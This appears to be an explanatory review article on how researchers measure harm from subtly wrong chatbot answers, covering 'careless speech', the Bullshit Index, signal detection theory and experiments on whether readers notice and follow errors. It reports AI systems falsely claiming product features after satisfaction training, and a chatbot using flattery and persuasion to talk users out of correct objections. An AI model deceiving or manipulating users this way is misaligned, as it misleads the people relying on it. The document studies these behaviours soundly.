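# Measuring harm from subtly wrong AI answers that users cannot easily detect

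## What a subtle error is and how it can do harm

AI chatbots answer factual questions in fluent prose, and most of the content is right. A subtle error is a fault in an otherwise plausible answer that a typical reader would not notice without expertise or checking. It may be a figure that is slightly off or a guess stated as fact. Researchers in computer science, psychology and law are trying to establish how much these errors harm individual readers and shared knowledge. This is difficult because readers cannot report errors they do not notice.

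Chatbots run on large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word, using patterns in their enormous body of training text. Developers then adjust the models using people's ratings of sample answers, a step known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters may reward an answer for sounding helpful as well as for being true.

### One question, five faulty answers

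Suppose a parent asks a chatbot when a baby can start eating honey. The usual medical advice is to wait until 12 months, because honey can carry spores of the bacterium that causes infant botulism, a rare but serious illness.

An answer claiming that hospitals must by law feed honey to every newborn would be a blatant fabrication. Most readers would doubt it even if they knew nothing about botulism, because it clashes with ordinary experience. An answer saying that babies can have honey from six months is harder to recognize as wrong. Many babies start solid food at about that age, so the number looks right, and a parent who doesn't already know the advice to wait until 12 months has no reason to doubt it. Another answer might correctly give 12 months but leave out that the advice also covers honey stirred into water or smeared on a pacifier, in which case it contains no false statement for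 the parent to notice.

Unearned confidence is even harder to see. The parent mentions that the eight-month-old baby swallowed some honey last week, and the chatbot replies that she is certainly fine. The reply will usually turn out right because the illness is rare, but no one could know that from a chat, and a parent who believes it may not watch for symptoms. Finally, the answer might open by saying that paediatricians are split over whether honey endangers infants, when they agree that it does. This is false balance, which means presenting a settled question as if informed opinion were evenly divided, and a lay reader can easily mistake it for fairness. Such a reader would probably catch the invented law but miss the other errors.

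How subtle an error is depends partly on its size and partly on what the reader already knows. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to summarise a paper that Illingworth had co-written, a qualitative study of poetry workshops with two community groups in Manchester and Bristol. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper did not cover memory and contained no such figure. The summary also gave a publication year that was off by one. The invented finding was a gross error, but the summary was confident and well written, and a reader who did not know the paper could not have caught the error from the summary alone.

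### Careless speech

The fullest definition of the problem comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) of the Oxford Internet Institute. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, they call AI text that lacks appropriate care for truth "careless speech". They attribute the lack of care to the companies' design decisions, because care is a human quality that a model can neither have nor lack.

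Their definition covers both form and content. In form, the text must respond to a factual prompt and reach the user as authoritative, objective or factually correct. A prompt counts as factual if a good answer needs facts, even when the question asks for an opinion. Their example is a question about the best way to cook a steak, which a good answer would address with real cooking techniques. A text counts as authoritative, objective or factually correct if an average user would reasonably take it as true, even if it doesn't claim authority. Users normally would when a text makes factual claims without expressing doubt. In content, the text must have at least one of seven deficiencies.

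| Deficiency | Example |
|---|---|
| Factual inaccuracies or inventions | A ChatGPT biography gave the wrong birthplace for one of the paper's lead authors |
| Unrepresentative sources | A history of philosophy covers Western thinkers only |
| Incompleteness | The advice on honey omits the pacifier |
| No signs of uncertainty | An answer gives one exact death toll for a medieval battle on which the chronicles disagree widely |
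| No references | An answer asserts that trials support a food supplement and cites none |
| References not based on the text cited | A reading list pairs a real historian with a book she never wrote |
| Inaccurate summary of a cited text | Bing described a scandal behind the indictment of Boris Johnson, who was never indicted, and linked to a general news story about Johnson and Donald Trump |

The birthplace and the indictment are real outputs that Wachter and colleagues recorded in 2023; the other rows are illustrations.

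Four of the seven can occur even when every sentence in an answer is true: unrepresentative sources, incompleteness, missing signs of uncertainty and missing references. A fact-checker going through such an answer claim by claim would pass it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) develops the point about uncertainty furthest. Even if a model is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, the reader sees only the wording, and teaching material without any markers of doubt can hide how provisional the knowledge is.

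The definition is also very wide. Read literally, it covers the answer "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, if the answer comes without a source. A count based on that reading would include nearly every unsourced answer and reveal little about harm. The definition is surely meant to be narrower, since the paper also describes careless speech as subtle inaccuracies that only an expert could detect, and predicts it mostly where questions are ambiguous, complex or time-sensitive, or where the correct answer is not the most common one in the training text. But anyone measuring careless speech still has to decide which of the seven deficiencies to count, and how serious each must be.

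### Misinformation, disinformation and bullshit

Careless speech overlaps with misinformation more than Wachter and colleagues allow. They quote the European Union's European Democracy Action Plan, which defines misinformation as false or misleading content that people share without harmful intent, and disinformation as content that someone spreads to deceive or to secure economic or political gain. Careless speech is plainly different from disinformation, since nobody set out to make the parent believe that honey is safe at six months. Wachter and colleagues distinguish it from misinformation by its lesser degree of falsehood and its slower harms. Yet a wrong age for honey is false content without harmful intent, which fits the EU's definition of misinformation well enough. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) classes AI hallucinations, plausible outputs with false or fabricated content,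 as a distinct form of misinformation, which it provisionally defines as any content that contradicts the best available evidence. An answer that contradicts no evidence but still misleads, such as the advice without its caveat, falls outside even this definition.

The other rival term is "bullshit". In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described its essence as "indifference to how things really are". Unlike a liar, who believes that the statement is false, a bullshitter is not concerned with whether it is true. Frankfurt explicitly excludes mistakes, even careless ones, because the person who makes them was at least trying to get things right. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues that the word is a more useful and more accurate description of what goes wrong in language models. The paper separates hard bullshit, which requires an active attempt to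 deceive, from soft bullshit, which requires only the indifference. Wachter and colleagues accept that this would describe a model without any constraints, but reply that developers tune commercial models towards truth among other goals, so the indifference is not complete.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, made the indifference into something one can calculate. Their Bullshit Index uses two quantities for each statement: *p*, the probability that the model assigns to the statement's being true, and *y*, which is 1 if the model's answer presents the statement as true and 0 if it presents it as false. The index is

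1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y* over many statements. Near 0, the answers follow the model's own estimates. Near 1, they bear no relation to them. Because of the absolute value, a model that systematically inverted its estimates would also score near 0, which agrees with Frankfurt: a consistent liar is not indifferent to the truth.

The same researchers simulated a shop in which a model helps customers find products. They compared Llama-3-8b, a small open model, before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. When the model had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% after. When the information showed that the feature was absent, the false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers think the training weakened the link between the model's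 estimates and its claims more than it damaged the estimates themselves.

A small model trained to please is weak evidence about commercial products. The index is also hard to use as a measure of harm because it compares the model's claim only with the model's own estimate. If a model assigns a high probability to six months and answers "six months", the index stays low. Frankfurt would call the answer a mistake, but the parent still comes away with the wrong age.

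### The two harms

Wachter and colleagues name two harms to readers. The harm of being misinformed is immediate: someone reads careless speech and forms an inaccurate belief. They set aside later consequences, such as financial loss, because existing law already deals with them. By their account, the parent who believes the six-month answer has been harmed even if the child never eats honey. This harm is definite, since a researcher can ask people what they believe, though it may seem slight.

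The second harm is the slow, collective erosion of knowledge, of shared social truths and of rigorous ways of making and testing claims. One cause is homogenisation. A model tends to reproduce whatever its training text contains most often, so majority accounts of history spread and minority accounts fade. Another cause is the pollution of common reference works, from which errors can pass into the training data of later models. The paper illustrates this with a case of human error, the Scots edition of Wikipedia. A teenager in the United States who did not speak Scots wrote most of the entries by translating single words from a dictionary and keeping English sentence structure. The pages had little traffic and so received little scrutiny, and they gave the false impression that Scots is English in a humorous accent. In a test the paper reports from January 2024, ChatGPT was asked to answer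 in Scots and produced accented English. This is consistent with the errors having entered its training data, though a single reply cannot establish where the model's Scots came from.

They say these harms "resist easy quantification, measurement and mitigation". In the University of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation*, Wachter called them "subtle, immaterial harms that are difficult to measure over time". The paper's argument suggests that they are hard to measure because spotting the errors takes expertise, and because the damage builds up over many exposures, as environmental damage does, rather than causing an injury or loss on a particular day. The difficulty is also legal, because under the liability rules the EU was negotiating in 2024, a claimant would have had to prove that an AI output caused a specific damage.

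The claim seems much stronger for the collective harm than for the individual one. To find out whether an answer misinforms people, a researcher can show it to one group, show a correct answer to another, and compare what the two groups believe. Researchers can't test the collective harm this way because they have no comparable society without chatbots. For both harms, though, researchers must first agree on what counts. Wachter and colleagues concede that observers can justifiably disagree over whether a given output is careless speech. Liang and colleagues found such disagreement when they asked 1,200 people in one study and 300 in another to judge AI answers for several kinds of bullshit. Agreement among participants was between 0.03 and 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

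### From error to harm

An error in an answer does no damage by itself. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a team at Google DeepMind, explained this with the case of misinformation. Tests of a model's capabilities can indicate whether it is likely to produce false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who uses the system, in what setting and with what labelling, so researchers have to study people as well. Effects on public knowledge depend in turn on norms of sharing information and on institutions that check facts. These layers of evaluation, which the team calls capability, human interaction and systemic impact, can be drawn out into a chain of six questions:

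1. How often are the answers wrong?
2. Does the reader notice?
3. Does the reader act on the answer?
4. How long does the false belief last?
5. What is at stake?
6. How far does the error spread?

Which of two models has the lower error rate can depend on whether errors are counted by claim or by response. A chart by OpenAI, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives both rates for four models that the company has since superseded. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%. GPT-4o thus did slightly worse by claim and slightly better by response, though the gaps are too small to matter much in themselves.

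Next comes the detection rate, the share of wrong answers that readers identify as wrong. If a chatbot gives *N* answers with an error rate *e*, and the detection rate is *d*, then

unnoticed errors = *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*).

A chatbot that makes fewer errors can still mislead more readers if they notice a smaller share of those errors. In a hypothetical example, two chatbots each give 1,000 answers. Chatbot A makes 100 errors and its readers notice 70% of them, leaving 30 unnoticed. Chatbot B makes 50 errors and its readers notice 20%, leaving 40 unnoticed. To mislead no more readers than A, B would need its readers to notice at least 40% of its errors, since 50 × 0.6 = 30.

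Such a reversal could realistically happen, because developers may well remove the obvious errors first, and people who seldom catch a chatbot's mistakes may stop checking its answers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) offers a related account, in which readers miss errors because they rely on mental shortcuts that favor plausible wording and because checking is a burden. If this is right, a benchmark that tests the model without readers cannot identify the errors that matter most, however many questions it contains.

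The formula uses averages, which can mislead when serious errors are harder to notice. Suppose that 90 of chatbot A's 100 errors are trivial and readers notice 75% of those, while the other 10 are serious and readers notice only 25%. Readers then notice 67.5 trivial errors and 2.5 serious ones, so the overall detection rate is 70%. Someone who applied that rate to the 10 serious errors would expect 3 to go unnoticed, but the actual number is 7.5. An estimate of harm therefore requires detection rates by severity, which a study leaves out if it reports one rate for all kinds of error.

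The harm a wrong answer can do depends on who asks. The six-month answer is dangerous for the parent of a seven-month-old but only a minor error in a student's essay. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) accounts for this when scoring AI advice. It rates how likely the advice is to harm a particular user and how severe that harm would be, each on a separate scale from 1 to 7. Advice to take on a major debt gets the top likelihood rating when the user has no income. Generic advice that ignores a vulnerable user's circumstances gets a 4, even though the same advice might be sound for most people.

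The harm then depends on whether the user acts on the error, how long they believe it, and whether it spreads to others. A parent may believe the six-month answer but never buy honey, or may read the correct age on the jar a day later. If the parent has meanwhile posted the answer in a parents' group, it has reached people who never used the chatbot, and a study of the chatbot's users will not include them.

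### The comparison condition

Suppose that 1,000 parents ask a chatbot when a baby can safely eat honey, and 40 come away with the wrong age. Whether the chatbot has done harm on balance depends on what the 1,000 parents would otherwise have believed. If 90 would have been wrong after using a search engine, the chatbot has prevented a net 50 false beliefs. If 10 would have been wrong after asking a nurse, it has added a net 30. The comparison condition is whatever people would have used instead of the AI, such as a search engine, a nurse or their own knowledge. The choice of comparison condition can determine whether the same chatbot is measured as harmful or beneficial.

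Experiments on wrong answers often compare people who read a wrong AI answer with people who read a correct one. The difference between the groups measures the harm the error causes. This is easy to confuse with the overall effect of having the chatbot, which the experiment does not measure because most of the chatbot's answers are right and the experiment leaves out the good they do. Measuring the overall effect requires a comparison group that works without the AI.

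*AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study that made this second kind of comparison. Researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute asked 416 people to check an AI's answers for problems with facts, bias and unsafe actions, some alone and others with an AI assistant. Overall, the help made little difference. People working alone reached the right verdict 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.7% with one assistant and 64.5% with another. But when the AI was wrong, people working alone caught 36.7% of the mistakes, while people with help caught 20.6%. When the AI was right, people with help did better than those without, and this gain almost exactly offset the loss in the overall score.

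## Experiments on whether people notice errors

In the study that Illingworth describes, people working alone had a 36.7% detection rate. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many correct answers they also marked as wrong, because someone who marks every answer as wrong will catch every mistake. Researchers measuring how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones usually plant the errors themselves.

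### How to plant an error

The researchers start with questions and answers they have checked, then write altered versions of each answer that contain a minor or major error. For the honey question, a minor error might be saying that honey is safe from six months, and a major one might be recommending it from birth. The researchers keep the length and tone the same because readers might otherwise react to the wording instead of the error.

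Each reader then gets a mixture of correct and altered answers, but only one version of each, because someone who saw both "12 months" and "six months" would know that one was wrong. The researchers randomly assign which version each reader sees. Otherwise, the altered answers might be for the harder questions, and readers would seem bad at spotting errors when they just knew little about those topics. Finally, readers rate each answer's accuracy or mark it as right, wrong or unsure.

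The main advantage of planting errors is that the researchers know exactly where each one is. If a study uses unaltered chatbot answers, experts must first find the errors, and they may miss some or disagree about others.

The detection rate depends on how researchers count "unsure" responses. Suppose 100 people read the six-month answer, and 40 call it wrong, 25 are unsure and 35 accept it. The detection rate is 40% if only a firm verdict counts, but 65 people have doubts and might check the answer before acting on it. Prior knowledge also affects the rate, because a parent who has read about infant botulism can reject six months without any skill in judging AI answers. To measure what readers can detect from the answer itself, researchers have to ask them beforehand what they know about the subject, and analyze separately those who already know the correct answer.

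### Telling judgment from suspicion

Psychologists separate good judgment from general suspicion with signal detection theory, which they took over from radar engineering in the 1950s. A radar operator had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft or noise, and could catch more aircraft simply by reporting more blips. A reader of AI answers can likewise catch more errors by doubting more answers. There are four possible outcomes:

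| | Reader flags the answer | Reader accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Answer is right | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate, *H*, also called the detection rate, is the share of wrong answers that the reader flags. The false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of right answers that the reader flags.

According to the theory, every answer leaves the reader with some amount of doubt. Wrong answers leave more doubt on average, but the amounts overlap, because a true statement can sound odd and a false one can sound ordinary. The reader flags an answer when the doubt exceeds a personal threshold, the criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the average doubt for wrong answers and the average doubt for right ones, in standard deviations. Its symbol is *d*′, pronounced "d prime":

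*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A reader who flags right and wrong answers equally often has a *d*′ of 0. A reader with a *d*′ of 1 who sees a right and a wrong answer side by side will pick out the wrong one about 76% of the time. The criterion has its own formula,

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

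which gives 0 for a reader who leans neither way and a negative number for one inclined to flag.

Suppose that readers flag 60% of wrong answers (the hit rate, *H*) and 45% of right ones (the false alarm rate, *F*). Then *z*(*H*) is 0.25, *z*(*F*) is −0.13 and *d*′ is about 0.38. If these readers saw a right and a wrong answer side by side, they would pick out the wrong one only 61% of the time. Researchers then put a warning above the answers, and the hit rate rises to 70% and the false alarm rate to 56%. For every 100 wrong and 100 right answers, readers now catch 10 more errors but also reject 11 more correct answers. The criterion has moved from −0.06 to −0.34, which means that readers are more willing to flag any answer. They are no better at telling wrong answers from right ones, because *d*′ is 0.52 − 0.15 = 0.37, almost unchanged. Someone who looked only at the hit rate would conclude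 that the warning worked. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 45%, *d*′ would have risen to 0.65.

More suspicion may still be worthwhile. A parent who doubts the correct advice on honey and waits until the baby is 14 months old loses nothing, but doubting correct advice to take a sick baby to hospital may do great harm. *d*′ does not measure these consequences.

The formula also assumes that doubt varies equally for right and wrong answers. This is questionable when an experiment mixes obvious errors with nearly invisible ones, because doubt will then vary more for wrong answers than for right ones. In that case, *d*′ can change just because readers become more suspicious. Researchers can test for this by asking readers how sure they are of each verdict and comparing hits with false alarms at several levels of certainty.

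### Minor errors, major errors and a real warning

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of warning readers about errors. The study showed 419 people questions with answers that were genuine, slightly false or badly false. Only some readers saw a warning that the answers might be inaccurate. Readers judged how accurate each answer was, and they could like, dislike or share it as they would on social media.

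Readers rated the genuine answers as the most truthful, those with minor errors as less truthful, and those with major errors as the least truthful. Likes and shares followed a similar order. Readers could therefore tell the kinds of answer apart to some extent, but they found minor errors harder to recognize than major ones. This means a detection rate depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant, and the same readers would have appeared much better at spotting errors if most of them had been major.

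The warning raised detection without significantly lowering the ratings of genuine answers. This is better than the hypothetical case above, where readers became just as suspicious of correct answers. The warning seems to have improved sensitivity, perhaps because it made people read more carefully and compare the answers with what they knew. With 419 readers, the study would probably have detected an 11-point rise in false alarms, but it might have missed a small one.

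The notices under commercial chatbots probably do less good than the warning in the experiment. In the experiment, 12 of every 18 answers were false, so readers who took the warning seriously soon found that it was justified. Someone who uses a chatbot daily sees the same notice next to hundreds of correct answers and has good reason to stop reading it.

### Conversational style and checking tools

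Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State had less success with a small warning icon. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes their online experiment with 477 people, who believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a prompt from a list and received false information in reply, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some participants got a highly conversational chatbot and others a less conversational one, and all then rated its credibility. The conversational version made the information seem more credible, even when the claim was blatantly false.

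Liao and Sundar think that a conversational manner weakens people's usual belief that machines lack intuition and a human touch. The result is worrying because the ginger claim is a gross error that general knowledge ought to expose. But it doesn't establish that a friendly manner makes people worse at telling true from false. Every participant received false information, so the study couldn't measure how often people wrongly doubted true information. The conversational chatbot may have made people more trusting of everything it wrote, including correct answers.

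Researchers can separate these possibilities by varying style and accuracy independently. Some readers get a curt answer and others a friendly one, and in each group half the answers are right and half are wrong. If friendliness raises belief in right and wrong answers alike, it has mainly shifted the criterion. If it raises belief in the wrong answers more, it has reduced sensitivity, which is the greater worry because making readers more suspicious of every answer would not correct it.

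The experiment also varied the means of checking. One group saw an icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second group had to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, a third could click it if they wished, and a fourth had neither icon nor button. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and nearly half of those with a choice did so. Some of the people who chose to click probably had doubts already, but that cannot explain the loss of trust among those who had to click. Because the button gave both groups new evidence, their loss of trust suggests that people accept a correction when they see one. It does not show whether they can spot an error unaided.

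The icon may have failed where the warning in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues succeeded because the tasks differed. Nahar and colleagues' readers judged the accuracy of a series of answers, whereas Liao and Sundar's participants saw a single answer while trying out what they thought was a new product. A warning may mainly help people who are already checking for errors.

### The length of the answer

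Long explanations give readers more to check, but they also look more thorough. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, examined this at the software company SAP with 24 working professionals and 15 reasoning problems. The problems came from a modified version of the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. OpenAI's GPT-5 analyzed each problem step by step and ended with a yes or no, and participants judged whether its response was correct. The researchers left eight responses correct and changed only the final conclusion in the other seven.

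One problem included the statement that free speech is an important right in modern society, and that no country which dictates opinions by law can be called a democracy. The question was whether this assumes that free speech has not always been important to democracy. GPT-5's answer was no, on the grounds that the statement is about the present and would hold whatever the history. An altered response would have followed similar reasoning with a "yes". A reader could catch such an error without knowing anything about the subject, because the conclusion contradicts the reasoning just before it.

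Participants nevertheless missed most of them. The researchers sorted the responses into short, medium and long, within a range of 42 to 150 words, and estimated how often participants judged each kind correctly. Their estimates also yield false alarm rates, and from those a *d*′ for each length:

| Length of response | Wrong responses flagged | Correct responses flagged | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
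| Short | 24.5% | 28.5% | −0.12 |
| Medium | 54.2% | 18.9% | 0.99 |
| Long | 30.7% | 20.5% | 0.32 |

With short responses, participants flagged correct conclusions slightly more often than wrong ones, so they did no better than chance. They did best on both counts with medium responses. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a medium length may be a "sweet spot", with enough reasoning to engage readers without overwhelming them.

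The evidence that people detect errors best in medium-length responses is thin. There were only seven wrong responses across the three lengths, an average of two or three per length, so the medium ones may simply have contained errors that were easier to see. The statistical model allows for differences in difficulty between questions, but it can't estimate them well from so few. The 95% confidence intervals for the detection rates are also wide, at 13% to 42% for short responses and 36% to 71% for medium ones. A firmer test would present the same error in a short, a medium and a long version. The finding that people generally missed the errors is more convincing than the effect of length, since it holds for all three lengths.

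Some participants noticed that the conclusion didn't match the reasoning. One wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Others trusted the reasoning and accepted the conclusion without comparing the two. The researchers propose displaying the reasoning and the conclusion separately to make mismatches easier to notice.

*Plausibility as Failure*, discussed earlier, also examines how readers come to overlook errors. Of the six communication researchers at the University of Aveiro in Portugal who carried out the work, one collected and anonymized answers from four chatbots, three evaluated the answers, and two analyzed the evaluations. The first round had ten prompts about real events, and the second had seven about everyday problems. The third had six prompts about things that did not exist, to test whether the chatbots would answer as if those things were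 real and whether the evaluators would notice.

The evaluators tended to reward long answers and large numbers of references, even when the references were poor. Asked about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Google's Gemini produced 1,551 words and Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, produced 386, but Gemini's answer was not correspondingly better. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) similarly found that longer answers raise users' confidence even when the answers are less accurate. The evaluators also seldom objected when information was in the wrong place. When a prompt asked for a trip to Japan in mid-May to see the cherry blossom, Le Chat recommended three blossom festivals that would already be over, and mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by then.

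The evaluators also had trouble distinguishing between the criteria. Some treated a question about correctness as one about depth and marked down answers that were correct but brief. On one question about a train journey, one evaluator gave the answer the lowest mark for relevance because it contained no timetable, a second gave it a middling mark for much the same reason, and the third gave it full marks without comment.

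*Plausibility as Failure* had only three evaluators and reports no detection rates, so it does not measure how often people notice errors. The analysts also used their own reading as the answer key, so when they disagreed with an evaluator, there was no independent way to tell who was right. The paper is useful because it records the evaluators' reasons. These are consistent with the results from SAP, in that readers seem to rely on an overall impression of an answer instead of checking each part.

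### Professionals and trained readers

A co-author of the poetry paper could reject the invented 27% immediately. Knowing the subject must help when an error falls squarely within it, but professional training in general appears to offer less protection. The participants at SAP worked in fields such as finance, consulting, health care and public administration, and most regularly analyzed information or made decisions at work, but their best detection rate was only 54%.

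The Aveiro evaluators were academics who knew the purpose of the study, and some of the team researched teaching. One trick prompt asked what had changed in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly answered that the charter does not exist, but then listed changes anyway, based on other UNESCO documents. None of the three evaluators reported this. Neither study can show how much expertise helps, however, because neither gave the same answers to non-experts. Measuring this would require specialists and non-specialists to judge the same drafts, some with planted errors that take specialist knowledge to catch and some with errors that anyone could catch.

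Software now drafts medical notes for clinicians to review. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a 2026 study at the Yale School of Medicine in which first-year students revised their own clinical notes with the help of AI drafts. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long the patient had had a symptom, but the quality of the students' notes generally held up. Unlike most readers of AI answers, these students could compare the drafts with notes they had written themselves. A doctor who signs a draft without independent notes has to remember what is missing. The study measured the quality of the finished notes, not how many omissions the students noticed, so it provides little evidence of how many they would have caught by reading the drafts alone.

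Professionals also work under conditions that discourage checking. Axios cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who passed on AI-generated content without validating it, mainly because nobody around them was paying attention to the errors. People who do notice an error may still be persuaded to accept it. In a Harvard study of professionals at Boston Consulting Group, when people challenged answers they believed to be wrong, the chatbot responded with flattery and other forms of persuasion, and used more of them the harder people pushed. A single rating taken right after reading would count such a person as having detected the error, even if the chatbot then changed their mind.

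Training might help where general professional experience does not. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people which kinds of question an older model, GPT-3.5, tended to get wrong. Before and after the lesson, participants decided whether they would use the AI for each of the same 20 multiple-choice questions. They did not see its answers, so they were predicting errors rather than spotting them. Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average gain was large, at 0.88 standard deviations. People without graduate training in computer science gained more than those with it.

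The lesson also misled participants on some subjects. Their accuracy in predicting the model's failures fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, though it rose from 13% to 87% on global facts. Stringham and colleagues think accuracy fell because participants matched questions to descriptions that did not really fit. Part of the average gain may also come from seeing the questions twice, since no group repeated the test without the lesson. A description of a model's weaknesses goes out of date when the developer replaces the model, so users would have to keep learning new descriptions.

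The researchers had difficulty finding suitable participants. In a pilot with six paid online workers, they trusted only two to have understood the task. Some of the others gave nonsensical reasons for their choices, and the researchers eventually recruited doctoral students and their friends. Careless participants are a problem for any experiment on noticing errors. Someone who clicks at random flags right and wrong answers equally often, which pulls the average *d*′ towards 0 and makes readers in general look less able to notice errors than they are.

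### From planted errors to everyday use

Errors that chatbots make themselves could be harder or easier to catch than errors that researchers plant. A planted error is usually a single false detail in text written to fit the truth, so the surrounding sentences may reveal it, as the intact reasoning did at SAP. When a chatbot makes the error itself, the rest of the answer tends to be consistent with it. For example, a chatbot that wrongly says babies can eat honey at six months may add that their digestion is mature enough by then, which makes the wrong age more convincing. But researchers choose planted errors for their plausibility, while chatbots also make absurd mistakes that anyone would notice.

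Errors that language models make on their own often differ in kind from swapped facts. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee analyzed almost 5,000 summaries that ten language models wrote of scientific papers. According to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the summaries contained inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases. An exaggerated finding has no single wrong word, so experiments that change a date or number in a correct answer provide little information about how often people notice exaggeration.

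The alternative is to show people errors that chatbots really made. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers* reports that participants in a 2024 study of this kind were far too quick to believe the wrong answers. The same study found that newer models were more often right but also attempted more questions beyond their ability. This suggests that natural errors cluster on hard questions, which readers also know least about. A low detection rate may therefore be due to the difficulty of the questions as much as the persuasiveness of the answers, and researchers cannot separate the two without a correct answer to the same question for comparison.

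Instructions also matter because they can prompt participants to look for errors. Researchers at SAP asked participants, "Is the LLM's response correct?", which people rarely ask themselves when they want to know what to feed a baby. Liao and Sundar reduced this problem by telling participants that they were testing a health assistant. Another approach is to give people a task and check whether the error ends up in their work. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, whose experiments are described in Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, let people use ChatGPT for reasoning and knowledge questions and recorded whether they adopted its wrong answers. This measures overreliance, but it doesn't show whether people noticed the errors, since they can adopt an answer they doubt.

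The artificial frequency of errors is probably the most serious distortion in these experiments. Two thirds of the answers were false in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, and nearly half were wrong at SAP. The readers in the first worked case flag 60% of wrong answers and 45% of right ones. If 12 of 18 answers are wrong, about 73% of their flags are justified. If only 5 in 100 are wrong, the same readers flag about 3 wrong answers and 43 right ones, so only 7% of their flags are justified, and they would soon stop flagging so many answers.

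People who see few errors become more willing to accept what they are shown. For example, psychologists have found that people searching X-ray images of luggage miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare. Suppose the readers' *d*′ stays at 0.38, but experience with a mostly accurate chatbot leads them to flag only 5% of correct answers instead of 45%. Their detection rate would then fall from 60% to about 10%. Out of 1,000 answers containing 50 errors, they would miss about 45 errors, compared with 20 at the laboratory detection rate.

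## Experiments on what people do with wrong answers

People can notice that something is wrong with an AI's answer and still act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found this among radiology residents, who are doctors learning to read medical images. In a simulation, they assessed breast scans alongside an AI's estimate of the cancer risk, which was sometimes wrong. For each scan they chose a category on the standard scale of suspicion and, separately, a plan for the patient. In 19.4% of the cases where the estimate was wrong but the residents had chosen the right category, they still changed the plan to follow the AI. If the study had recorded only the categories, the residents would have appeared to resist the error in all of these cases.

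People can also avoid being misled by an error they never noticed, because they prefer their own answer or don't ask the AI. Whether an error leads to harm therefore depends on both whether people notice it and whether they follow it, and researchers have to measure each separately.

### Controlling whether the AI is right

To measure following, researchers decide at random whether the AI will be right or wrong on each question. They can then compare people's final answers with those of a group that has no AI. Another method is to ask each person twice, once before the AI's advice and once after it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes:

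| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | Incorrect self-reliance |

This method cannot measure reliance when the first answer and the advice agree. If a parent already believes that babies can eat honey at six months and the chatbot says the same, researchers cannot tell whether the parent relied on the chatbot. Asking for a first answer also makes people think the question through, which they might not do at home.

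Researchers need to measure how often people follow both right and wrong answers to know whether they can distinguish them. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers followed 58.7% of a chatbot's incorrect answers in clear-cut cases and 84.7% of the correct ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

### An assistant secretly set to be wrong

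*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Shaw and Nave preregistered the experiments, recording their predictions and planned analyses beforehand. Participants answered seven problems from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each problem has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

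Participants with AI had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could use it as much or as little as they liked and typed the final answers themselves. For each problem, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no AI. Those without AI solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with AI solved 71.0% when the assistant was set to be right, about 25 percentage points more than those without it, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, about 14 points less. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 65 without AI and 77 with it. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant.

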